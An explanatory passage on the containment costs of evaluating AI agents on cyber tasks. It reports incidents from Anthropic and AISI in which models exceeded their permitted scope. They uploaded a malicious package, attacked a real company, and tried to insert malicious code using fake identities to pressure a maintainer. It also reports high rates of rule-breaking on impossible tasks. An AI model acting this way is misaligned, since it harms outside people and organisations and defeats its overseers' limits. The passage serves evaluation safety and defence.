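A capable agent in a faulty environment can do damage outside it, so evaluators also have to pay for containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during flag-finding exercises, all built by one outside company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

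In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also faulted the models for disregarding evidence that their surroundings were real.

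Finding out what had happened took far more effort than running the exercises. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Claude found nothing else as serious. Even at one cent each, those reviews would have cost $92,000. Anthropic also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and set new requirements for partners that test its models without cyber safeguards.

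AISI's own incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. The worst was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, with fake identities used to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

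Faulty tasks contributed to this. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed. The institute is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, along with tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. A reference solution therefore helps to protect people outside the test as well as the validity of the score.

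Deliberately impossible tasks carry the same risk. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. An evaluator who uses impossible cyber tasks to count false passes has to expect this behaviour and pay for isolation that can contain it.

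In August 2026, OpenAI said that it would review how it and outside evaluators agree on scope, internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Each of these takes staff time before an agent makes its first attempt. Tighter isolation can also cause missed successes, because even a skilled agent will fail if it can no longer download a tool that the task requires. Evaluators therefore have to install the tools in advance and rerun the reference solutions with the network closed.
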